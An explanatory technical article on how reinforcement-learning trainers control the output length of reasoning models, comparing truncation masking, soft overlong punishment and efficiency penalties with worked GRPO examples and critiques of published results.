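# Length-control reward terms for reasoning models: overlong penalties, token budgets and efficiency penalties

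## Why do reasoning models write so much, and where can training act on length?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. It produces this text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and every token takes computing time. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Responses tend to get longer as this training continues. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses grew steadily longer throughout training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed the same growth in their own much smaller runs.

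Only part of the extra text improves accuracy. To remove the useless part, trainers add length terms to the training process that penalise, cap or otherwise steer the number of tokens. The effect of such a term depends heavily on the rest of the training setup.

### The training loop

For each question $x$, the current model samples a group of $G$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_G$. A response $y_i$ is everything the model writes in one attempt, including both reasoning and answer, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. Generation ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches the length limit, the maximum number of tokens the trainer allows. A response that reaches the limit is called truncated, and it usually contains no answer.

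A checker then compares each final answer with a known solution, or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns a verifiable reward $R_i$. Liu and colleagues set this reward to 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

What matters next is how each response did relative to its siblings. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well a response will turn out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, uses the group's own average instead. In the form that Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give, the advantage of response $i$ is

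$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_G}{G}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(R_1 - \mu)^2 + \dots + (R_G - \mu)^2}{G}}.$$

The advantage is positive if a response earned more than its group's average reward and negative if it earned less. If all $G$ responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal.

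The last step changes the model. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model under training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the copy that sampled the responses. For token $t$ of response $i$, the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that $\pi_\theta$ now gives that token, divided by the probability that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gave it. Each token contributes a term

$$u_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big),$$

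and each response contributes the average of its token terms, $S_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t u_{i,t}$. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\,(S_1 + \dots + S_G)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The product $\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i$ grows when the model makes the tokens of good responses more likely and those of bad responses less likely. Clipping keeps each update small, because once a ratio has moved by more than $\epsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of one response, and $1/G$ averages over the group. The final term penalises drift from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength $\beta$. Liu and colleagues drop this term because, they argue, a rule-based checker stays reliable as the model changes, unlike a learned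 judge of quality.

One small group will serve as the running example. The length limit is 8,000 tokens and $G = 4$.

| Response | Outcome | Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | correct | 1,000 | 1 | +1 |
| $y_2$ | correct | 3,000 | 1 | +1 |
| $y_3$ | wrong | 2,000 | 0 | −1 |
| $y_4$ | truncated, no answer | 8,000 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 too, and the advantages come out as $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$ for the correct responses and $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$ for the others. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation would give ±0.87 instead, with the same signs.)

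### What a correctness-only reward leaves open

The reward $R_i$ does not depend on the response length $|y_i|$. The response $y_2$ took three times as many tokens as $y_1$ to reach a correct answer, and both receive +1. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a correct answer earns the same reward at 2,000 tokens as at 50.

Indifference to length would only let it drift, so growth needs some further cause, and there are at least two candidates. If longer attempts at hard problems succeed more often, they receive more of the positive advantages, and training makes long attempts more likely. Liu and colleagues point to a cause unrelated to better reasoning. The factor $1/|y_i|$ reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong response. In their runs, responses under GRPO kept lengthening even after reward gains had slowed.

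GRPO also helps wasted tokens survive training because it applies the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$ to every token of a response. Suppose $y_2$ found its answer after 1,200 tokens and spent the other 1,800 checking it in several ways. The update raises the probability of those 1,800 tokens along with the ones that solved the problem.

A correctness-only reward can also affect length. In the worked group, the correct responses average 2,000 tokens and the unsuccessful ones 5,000, so this update favours shorter text only because the unsuccessful responses happen to be longer. The truncated response $y_4$ scores 0 because it ran out of room, though it might have reached a correct answer with more tokens. The length limit therefore acts as a crude length penalty, whether or not the trainer intended one.

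### Length that pays

On current models, more reasoning still improves accuracy on hard tasks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, collects figures reported by developers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has an adjustable effort setting, averages 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at effort 25. At effort 100 it averages 76.3% but writes roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. The gain can be smaller, as with GLM-5.3, which rises from 31.4% to 34.5% on its developer Z.ai's coding benchmark when its output per task grows from about 50,000 tokens to about 75,000. These averages show that extra tokens help on some questions, but not which ones.

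In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on easy and hard questions separately, with its reasoning mode on and off. On simple queries, such as the length of a one-metre rod in centimetres, reasoning raised accuracy from 96.9% to 98.3% and used 1,632 tokens a question. On hard puzzles and competition mathematics, it raised accuracy from 18.9% to 55.5%, and average output rose from about 1,500 tokens to about 12,000.

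This contrast is partly a result of how the questions were selected. Most of the easy set consists of general-knowledge queries that another model, Llama-4-Maverick, answered correctly in all eight attempts, so reasoning had little room to help. The hard set keeps only tasks on which a small reasoning model beat a large non-reasoning one by more than 10 points. The token counts are more informative than the accuracies. On the same simple queries, OpenAI's o3 used 235 reasoning tokens and its open model GPT-OSS-120B used 154, both with accuracy of about 97%. Evidently, not every capable reasoning model needs to spend 1,600 tokens on a unit conversion, so it is at least plausible that training can remove this behavior.

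### Evidence of overthinking

Overthinking means spending reasoning tokens that do not improve the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) first studied it systematically in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 successive solutions over 901 tokens, although the first was complete and correct after 39. Chen and colleagues also split responses to three sets of mathematics problems into separate solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the correct answer, the first solution had already reached it, typically in less than 60% of the tokens. The models wrote more rounds of solutions for easier problems, although their total token count rose with difficulty.

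On the other few per cent of questions, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right. A rule that stopped every response at its first answer would have lost those correct answers, and a model can't know whether a check is unnecessary until it has done it.

More recent studies cut the reasoning off at many points and force an answer at each. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which the forced answer matches the model's final answer. In five reasoning models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens come after that step. This measure can be computed without knowing the right answer, and it also counts tokens spent repeating a wrong answer as redundant.

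Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement, in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. With six open models of up to 32 billion parameters, they sampled 16 chains of thought for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They cut each chain roughly every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at every cut, which gave a curve of accuracy against reasoning length for each chain. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, ranging from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Early stretches of reasoning raised accuracy more often than they lowered it, and most later stretches had no measurable effect.

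The 64.3% is best read as an upper estimate of what a perfect stopping rule could save, for two reasons. Guan and colleagues locate the peak afterwards using the answer key, which a model doesn't have while it is reasoning. The model can also write up to 4,096 tokens of answer after each cut, so it could finish some of the work there, in text that doesn't count as thinking.

Guan and colleagues also find that accuracy at the end of the chain is 9.03 points below its peak, which suggests that late reasoning makes answers worse.

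That drop is less reliable than the share of tokens. A chain of average length, about 8,300 tokens, has some 32 cutting points. If the true chance of a right answer were 50% at every point, values measured from 16 answers each would still scatter by about 12 points. The highest of the 32 would typically be more than 20 points above 50%, even if later reasoning did no harm. In real chains the true chance is presumably further from 50%, which would reduce the scatter. But noise would still produce a pattern like the one measured, in which the drop is largest (16.98 points) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and smallest (1.83 points) on the competition problems of MATH500, where the share of surplus tokens is highest.

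Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of overthinking in *Thinking Past the Answer*. In both, the model keeps reasoning after it reaches a correct answer. It still ends on a correct answer in verbose overthinking, but ends on a wrong one in harmful overthinking. They worked mainly with models that reason about images, and found harmful overthinking in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. This suggests that the lost answers weren't all lucky guesses, since guessing correctly is easier with a short list of options. They also report that stopping early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but left harmful overthinking largely in place, so shortening a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make it more reliable.

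Some long responses fit neither description, because the model never finds the answer. Within one model family, *OckBench* (2025) records an average of 116,200 tokens and 21.5% accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B, against 26,200 tokens and 67.5% for the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Training that targeted only length would not address the small model's underlying difficulty in finding the answer.

### Where a trainer can act

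Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, divide the remedies into those that leave the model unchanged, such as prompting for brevity, and those that train it to write less. Trainers can intervene in five different parts of the training loop, and they can combine these interventions.

- The length limit caps $|y_i|$ itself: at 2,500 tokens instead of 8,000, the correct response $y_2$ would never reach its answer.
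- The treatment of truncated responses determines whether $y_4$ counts as an ordinary failure, drops out of the loss (truncation masking), or incurs a penalty that grows over the last stretch before the limit (soft overlong punishment).
- A length term in the reward changes $R_i$, so that $y_1$ can score higher than $y_2$ although both are correct.
- A token budget in the prompt changes $x$, which now states a target or maximum length for the reward to enforce.
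- The loss normalisation replaces the divisor $|y_i|$ with another, such as the total tokens of the group or a constant, and so changes how much each token of a long response weighs against each token of a short one.

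## What should happen to a response that hits the length limit?

Any trainer who sets a length limit also has to decide how to reward a truncated response, such as $y_4$ in the running group. The default is to score it as wrong, because the checker finds no correct answer in it. The trainer can instead mask it, or penalise length gradually before the limit.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against the default in *DAPO*, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released with its code and data. They argue that punishing truncation adds noise to the reward.

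### Is a truncated response really a failure?

Suppose two attempts at a question follow the same sound line of reasoning. One finishes after 7,950 tokens, and the other is cut off by the length limit but would have finished at 8,050. Only the finished attempt earns the reward for a correct answer, so the update makes every step of the unfinished one less likely, including the steps they share. Yu and colleagues call this reward noise, because penalizing a response for its length alone gives the model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was valid. When they masked truncated responses, they report, training became much more stable and accuracy rose.

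The amount of noise depends on what truncated responses contain, and many contain nothing worth protecting. Yu and colleagues themselves note that overly long samples often show gibberish and repeated words. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary experiments at Alibaba, about 10% of outputs were excessively repetitive and therefore abnormally long. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem early in the training of a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They started that run with a limit of 8,000 tokens so that meaningless text would stop sooner, and later raised the limit to 20,000.

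The same paper also compares the lengths of right and wrong answers from three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct responses averaged about 7,600 tokens and its incorrect ones about 19,400. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a response still running at the limit is wrong.

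*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report from Tencent, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with four different length limits. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 73.5% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 79.9% with 64,000, 81.6% with 96,000 and 82.8% with 128,000. Presumably some of the responses that the lowest limit cut short would have reached a correct answer.

*Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a post by kalomaze, who blogs about model training, argues against discarding responses that run too long. People who use the finished model don't discard those responses, so a trainer who does is optimising for something other than what users will get. On this view, the zero for $y_4$ is correct because an unfinished response is useless to whoever asked the question.

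Much of this disagreement depends on why the limit was set. Failing to finish is a real failure if the deployed model will face the same limit as in training, or if the trainer set a low limit on purpose to shorten the reasoning. But if the trainer chose 8,000 tokens to save computing time and users will later allow 32,000, a reward of zero penalizes some reasoning that would have worked within the longer limit.

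### Masking before or after the advantages

Masking takes $y_4$ out of the loss, and trainers can do this at two points in the calculation. The results differ.

In late masking, as it can be called, the trainer computes the advantages over all four responses and then drops the tokens of $y_4$. The reward of 0 for $y_4$ still counts in the group mean, so the other advantages stay at +1, +1 and −1.

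In early masking, the trainer removes $y_4$ first. The remaining rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with mean 2/3 and standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(1/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2}{3}} \approx 0.47.$$

The two correct responses now get $(1/3)/0.47 \approx 0.71$ each, and the wrong one gets $(-2/3)/0.47 \approx -1.41$. The wrong response gets a larger penalty than before because the average reward is higher.

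The difference is larger when every response that finishes is correct. If three responses are correct and the fourth runs out of tokens, late masking gives each correct response an advantage of +0.58, while early masking leaves three identical rewards, so there is no training signal. If only one of the four finishes, and it is correct, late masking gives it an advantage of +1.73, while early masking leaves no other response to compare it with. Late masking therefore still rewards the model for finishing correctly when its other attempts did not finish.

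Masking usually appears to happen late, after advantages are computed. kalomaze says that DAPO computes advantages for the whole group before dropping the overlong samples, and objects that the baseline then includes responses that are excluded from the update. Yu and colleagues describe masking the loss of truncated samples, which also suggests that masking comes after the rewards are computed. The *Advanced RL Documentation* for Unsloth, a widely used fine-tuning library, describes an option, off by default, that excludes truncated completions from the loss. This appears to remove their tokens from the update but leave their rewards in the mean.

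Both versions leave a loophole, because running past the limit costs nothing. Take the group's advantages as given, and suppose that the model is 7,000 tokens into a question and could now give an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Under late masking, the expected advantage of answering is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4,$$

while a response that runs past the limit contributes 0. On this rough calculation, training favours running on whenever the chance of being right is below the group's average reward, here 50%. Early masking makes the loophole larger. The expected advantage of the same answer falls to −0.78, and the break-even chance rises to 67%, the average among finished responses. If the trainer scores truncation as wrong, running on earns −1, and any answer with some chance of being right is better.

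Masking can make overlong responses more likely without any planning by the model. Updates lower the probability of finished wrong answers and skip overlong responses, so some of the probability can move to the overlong ones. Late masking does favour correct finished responses over the rest of the group, so kalomaze's description of masking as "the absence of pressure" is slightly too strong for it. But it puts no direct pressure on overlong responses, and when few finished answers are correct, little else keeps them from becoming more likely.

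### How soft overlong punishment works

The third treatment adds a length term to the reward. Write $s$ for the length at which the punishment interval starts and $w$ for its width, so that the interval ends at the length limit, $s + w$. In these symbols, Yu and colleagues define

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le s \\[4pt] -\dfrac{|y| - s}{w} & \text{if } s < |y| \le s + w \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > s + w \end{cases}$$

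and add it to the correctness reward, which in their runs is +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They set the limit to 20,480 tokens and the interval to 4,096, so responses of up to 16,384 tokens incur no penalty. At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the interval, the term is

$$-\frac{18{,}432 - 16{,}384}{4{,}096} = -0.5.$$

| Length in tokens | Length term | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
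|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

DAPO scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer −1, and subtracts at most 1 for length. A correct answer at the length limit therefore gets 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. This ordering depends on the scale of the correctness reward. If a trainer uses the same penalty but scores answers 1 or 0, both answers get 0. The verl training library has a separate factor for the size of the penalty, which the trainer can lower so that the correct answer scores higher again.

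The order of the rewards also doesn't determine whether a response's advantage is positive or negative. Yu and colleagues sample 16 responses per question. If 14 are correct and short, one is wrong and short, and one is correct but ends at the limit, the mean reward is about 0.81. The correct response at the limit earns 0, so its advantage is about −1.5 and training makes it less likely. The wrong response has an even lower advantage, about −3.4.

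The penalty only indirectly reduces the noise that Yu and colleagues object to. A truncated response has no answer, so it scores −1 for correctness and −1 for length, a total of −2. The same reasoning would have scored 0 if it had reached a correct answer just inside the limit. The jump at the limit is therefore 2 points, the same as without the penalty. But the penalty also lowers the scores of finished responses in the last 4,096 tokens, which pushes the model's typical length down and should leave fewer responses near the limit.

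The interval covers the last 1,600 of the 8,000 tokens in the running example if it keeps the same proportions as in DAPO. With answers scored +1 or −1, the group's rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −2. The treatments compare as follows.

| Response | Scored as wrong | Late masking | Early masking | Soft punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$, correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +1 | +0.71 | +0.96 |
| $y_2$, correct, 3,000 tokens | +1 | +1 | +0.71 | +0.96 |
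| $y_3$, wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | −0.58 |
| $y_4$, truncated | −1 | not in the loss | not in the loss | −1.35 |

Soft punishment gives truncated responses the lowest reward in the group, which shrinks the penalty on ordinary wrong answers. If enough responses in a group are truncated, a wrong answer can score above the group average.

Tan and colleagues ran into this problem with a blunter rule. They scored correct answers 1, wrong answers 0 and overlong responses −1, the last because they had seen repetitive outputs. In a group with one correct answer, one wrong answer and two overlong responses, the mean is −0.25 and the wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.30, so the update makes it more likely. They therefore clip the advantages after computing them, so that no wrong answer has a positive advantage and correct answers that lose score for length keep one. They compared training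 with and without the clipping and concluded that the wrongly signed advantages reduce accuracy. The comparison covers both corrections at once, together with a separate penalty on long correct answers, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss came from the overlong score.

### What DAPO's ablation can support

Yu and colleagues started with plain GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and reported accuracy on the 2024 AIME as they added their changes. Each figure is an average over 32 passes through the exam.

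| Training setup | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + truncation masking | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

Clip-higher raises the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Token-level loss changes how the loss is normalised, and dynamic sampling replaces questions whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

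The table shows a gain of 6 points when masking is added and 3 when soft punishment is added, but these figures don't isolate the effect of either one, because each gain depends on what the trainer had already added. Masking was added first, to plain GRPO, and some of its gain may be one that clip-higher or soft punishment would have produced on their own. Soft punishment came after masking had already dealt with part of the same problem. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues would have had to add each alone to the same baseline, and then remove each from the full recipe. The table also gives only one figure per row, with no spread over repeated training runs, on an exam where a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

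Two members of the DAPO team wrote verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running DAPO in that library. They explain that most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without masking because it overlapped with soft punishment in how it handled the longest outputs, so they left it out of the code. The run that reached 50% therefore did not include everything listed above it, and masking can't account for 6 of its 20 extra points.

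The guide also reports new runs of the later stages, again on the 2024 AIME. Accuracy was 44% without token-level loss or dynamic sampling, 50% with token-level loss, and 52% with both. The paper's figures are 41%, 42% and 50%. The total gain is similar, 8 points against 9, but token-level loss accounts for 6 points instead of 1, and dynamic sampling for 2 instead of 8. Some of this difference may come from the setup, since the 44% run used different hardware and an older software image. Even so, if the gains from these two changes can vary this much within one recipe, the 6- and 3-point gains from the truncation treatments deserve little weight.

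What survives is more modest. Masking probably helped an otherwise plain GRPO run, and a run without it can reach 50%.

### Tests that change only the treatment

He, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *VL Norm*, a paper mainly about a different way of averaging the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. All runs used dynamic sampling and clip-higher. Three also used token-level loss and differed only in how they treated long responses: one masked truncated responses, one applied soft punishment, and one did neither.

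Neither treatment helped. Masking gave the longest responses, which He and colleagues attribute to the lack of a penalty for overlong output. Soft punishment gave the shortest, and they think this limited exploration and accuracy.

This result is compatible with DAPO's result on masking. Yu and colleagues added masking to a plain GRPO run with known instabilities, whereas He and colleagues added it to a run that already had most of DAPO's other improvements. Masking may well stabilize training only when it is otherwise unstable, which would also fit the DAPO team's decision to drop masking.

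The test of soft punishment is limited evidence about DAPO's settings because its penalty covered two thirds of the permitted length, compared with one fifth in DAPO. The limit was 3,072 tokens and the punishment interval was 2,048, so the penalty began at 1,024 tokens. He and colleagues also describe their correctness reward as 1 or 0. If they kept the full penalty of 1, a correct answer of 2,048 tokens received only 0.5, and a correct answer at the limit received 0, the same as a short wrong answer. That is closer to a general efficiency penalty than to one that applies only near the limit, so it's not surprising that the model stopped exploring longer solutions.

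Chen, Min and colleagues instead tried masking as one of five ways to make a fine-tuned model write more. Like Yu and colleagues, they reasoned that an incomplete response may contain good work, and that treating it as wrong teaches the model to be brief. The other four methods selected questions or responses in which a long answer was correct, or gave a bonus for length or for reasoning words such as "wait" and "verify". All five methods lengthened the responses, but masking had a fairly small effect, much smaller than that of the length bonus. Accuracy fell with every method except the bonus for reasoning words.

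When they inspected the samples, they found that the share of responses that finished tended to fall as length grew, so more questions went unanswered. One would expect the loophole to cause this, but they describe it for the methods together, so it isn't clear how much is due to masking. The share of finished responses is still worth tracking in a masked run, because accuracy among them can look good even as fewer responses reach an answer.

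### What developers chose, and why

Du and colleagues used an unusually high limit of 128,000 tokens. They report that masking caused an unwanted, rapid growth in output length, and that soft punishment performed about as well as scoring truncated responses as wrong. They chose the simplest option and gave truncated responses a reward of 0. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is closer to practitioners' experience than to a measurement. The high limit may partly explain their results, since the choice of treatment matters little when few responses reach the limit. According to He and colleagues, their own findings agree with this report and with the one on rStar2-Agent, another reasoning model from 2025.

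Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 in the open, by contrast masked responses that hit the limit. According to kalomaze, the project's developers called masking essential to stability, especially when they made several updates on the same batch of responses. But training rewards then kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks fell. The developers attributed this to batch size and reported that the collapse went away when they raised the batch from 32 questions to 128. kalomaze suspects masking, because harder questions tend to need longer responses, so masking removes a disproportionate share of the training signal on those questions. On kalomaze's reading of the published curves, one of the large-batch runs also seems to be heading for a collapse. However, kalomaze concedes that too many things varied at once to establish masking as the cause.

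Training libraries also differ in how they treat truncated responses. SWIFT's *DAPO* page documents masking and repeats the argument about noisy rewards. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* offers soft punishment as a reward-shaping option, while NVIDIA's ProRLv2 guide, *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, lists a "stop properly" penalty for truncated responses. A trainer who reports using "DAPO" may therefore have masked truncated responses, penalised them or done neither. kalomaze notes that many public implementations leave out the soft punishment. If a run masks truncated responses without that penalty, nothing in its reward discourages responses from exceeding the limit.

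## How can a reward favour shorter correct answers?

Soft overlong punishment penalises neither of the two correct responses in the running group, $y_1$ with 1,000 tokens and $y_2$ with 3,000, because both end well before the punishment interval begins. An efficiency penalty favours shorter responses at every length, so it gives $y_1$ a higher reward than $y_2$.

The simplest version charges a fixed price for each token. If $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the price, response $i$ earns

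$$R_i - c\,|y_i|.$$

With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, $y_1$ gets a reward of 0.9 and $y_2$ gets 0.7. But on questions that need long answers, this penalty can favour a short wrong answer over a correct one. If the length limit allows it, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens gets −0.2, which is less than the −0.1 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. A much lower penalty would prevent this, but it would hardly affect short answers. Most published penalties therefore change the rule by measuring length relative to other responses, exempting wrong answers, penalising length less on hard questions, or counting only some of the tokens.

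### Comparing lengths within a group

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used an early penalty of this kind to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that it described in a report of January 2025. The reward places each response on a scale from the shortest length in its group, $L_{\min}$, to the longest, $L_{\max}$:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}.$$

A correct response receives $\lambda_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives $\min(0, \lambda_i)$, so it gets no bonus for being short but still loses reward for being long. If all responses are the same length, the term is zero. The trainer multiplies the term by a chosen weight and adds it to the correctness reward. Moonshot's researchers found that the penalty could slow early training, so they began without it and switched it on later.

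In the running group, lengths run from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The length term is 0.5 for $y_1$ and

$$0.5 - \frac{3{,}000 - 1{,}000}{8{,}000 - 1{,}000} \approx 0.21$$

for $y_2$. The wrong response $y_3$ gets 0 and the truncated $y_4$ gets −0.5. The gap between the two correct responses depends on the longest response in the group, even though that response failed. If $y_4$ had stopped at 2,500 tokens, the range would end at 3,000, and $y_2$ would get −0.5 instead of 0.21.

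Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare correct responses only with each other. Let $m$ be the mean length of the correct responses to a question and $s$ the standard deviation of those lengths. A wrong response earns 0, and a correct one earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{|y_i| - m}{s}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

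The sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so a correct response always earns more than $1 - \alpha$. Because the strength $\alpha$ is below 1, even a very long correct response earns more than a wrong one.

The correct responses in the running group, $y_1$ and $y_2$, have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000. Response $y_1$ is one standard deviation below the mean, where the sigmoid is about 0.27, and $y_2$ is one standard deviation above it, where the sigmoid is about 0.73. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $y_1$ receives a reward of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.27 \approx 0.95$ and $y_2$ receives $1 - 0.2 \times 0.73 \approx 0.85$.

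Standardising always places two correct responses of different lengths one standard deviation either side of their mean, so lengths of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens would also earn 0.95 and 0.85. The penalty therefore depends on which response is shorter but not on how many tokens it saves. Even after the model has become concise, its slightly longer correct answers still lose reward.

Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealised setting, maximising their objective does not reduce accuracy. They assume that the model could give a correct response to every question and that training can reach any distribution over responses. The policy that maximises the objective then always answers correctly. In real training, the available styles of solution each fail sometimes. Suppose that a long style is right 95% of the time and gets a reward of 0.85 when right, while a short style is right 88% of the time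 and gets 0.95. The short style has the higher expected reward, about 0.84 against 0.81, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

The measured loss of accuracy was smaller than that. Arora and Zanette trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for only 100 reinforcement learning steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1 point. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its average response on the 2024 AIME fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2 points. Training without the penalty also shortened the responses, so the penalty caused only part of the reduction. Compared with that unpenalised run, $\alpha = 0.2$ reduced token use by 22% on the AIME and by 77% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

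### Should wrong answers pay for length?

Wrong answers are often the longest, which is one reason to penalise their length. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and found that more than 60% of its failures were repetitive. One response contained the word "wait" 577 times. Arora and Zanette's reward would give that response zero, the same as a wrong answer of 500 tokens.

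The opposing argument concerns questions that the model never gets right. If all four responses in the running example were wrong but kept their lengths, only the fixed per-token penalty would distinguish them, and GRPO would give the following advantages.

| Length of the wrong response | Fixed price per token | Kimi k1.5 | Correct-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.93 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 2,000 | +0.56 | +0.58 | 0 |
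| 3,000 | +0.19 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 8,000 | −1.67 | −1.73 | 0 |

When all four answers in a group are wrong, a fixed per-token penalty favours the shortest one, so the model learns to give up quickly on the questions where it most needs to explore. Kimi's rule pushes the model away from the longest wrong answer without ranking the other three. A penalty applied only to correct answers provides no training signal from this group.

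Kimi's rule is therefore a compromise, although *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the penalties that apply only to correct solutions.

Another objection to penalising wrong responses is that it can favour truncated ones. If truncated responses score 0 and the trainer subtracts something from every finished wrong answer, a response that hits the limit scores higher than one that finishes with a mistake. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, give this as their reason for penalising only correct responses, even though they found about as much redundant text in wrong ones.

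### Charging less on hard questions

Xiang and colleagues object that most earlier penalties treat every question alike. A model might safely skip checking its work on a simple sum, but doing so on a competition problem could lead to a wrong answer. They wanted the penalty to be strong on easy questions and weak on hard ones, without anyone having to label the difficulty.

GRPO already provides a rough label, because the share of correct responses in a group, the solve rate $p$, is available at no extra cost. Xiang and colleagues' Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) multiplies the price of a token by it:

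$$R_i - c\,|y_i|\,\max\left(p, \frac{1}{G}\right).$$

The lower bound of $1/G$ keeps a small penalty on questions that no attempt solved. The formula has no correctness condition, so it also penalises wrong responses. Xiang and colleagues define the length symbol both as the length of the response and as a constant such as the maximum length. They must mean the response's own length, because a constant would lower every reward in the group equally and cancel out of the advantages. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) restates the formula with the response's own length.

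Xiang and colleagues set the penalty coefficient to $c = 10^{-7}$. In the example group, $p$ is 0.5, so $y_1$ earns 0.99995 and $y_2$ earns 0.99985. This gap of 0.0001 hardly affects the update compared with the difference of 1 between a right and a wrong answer.

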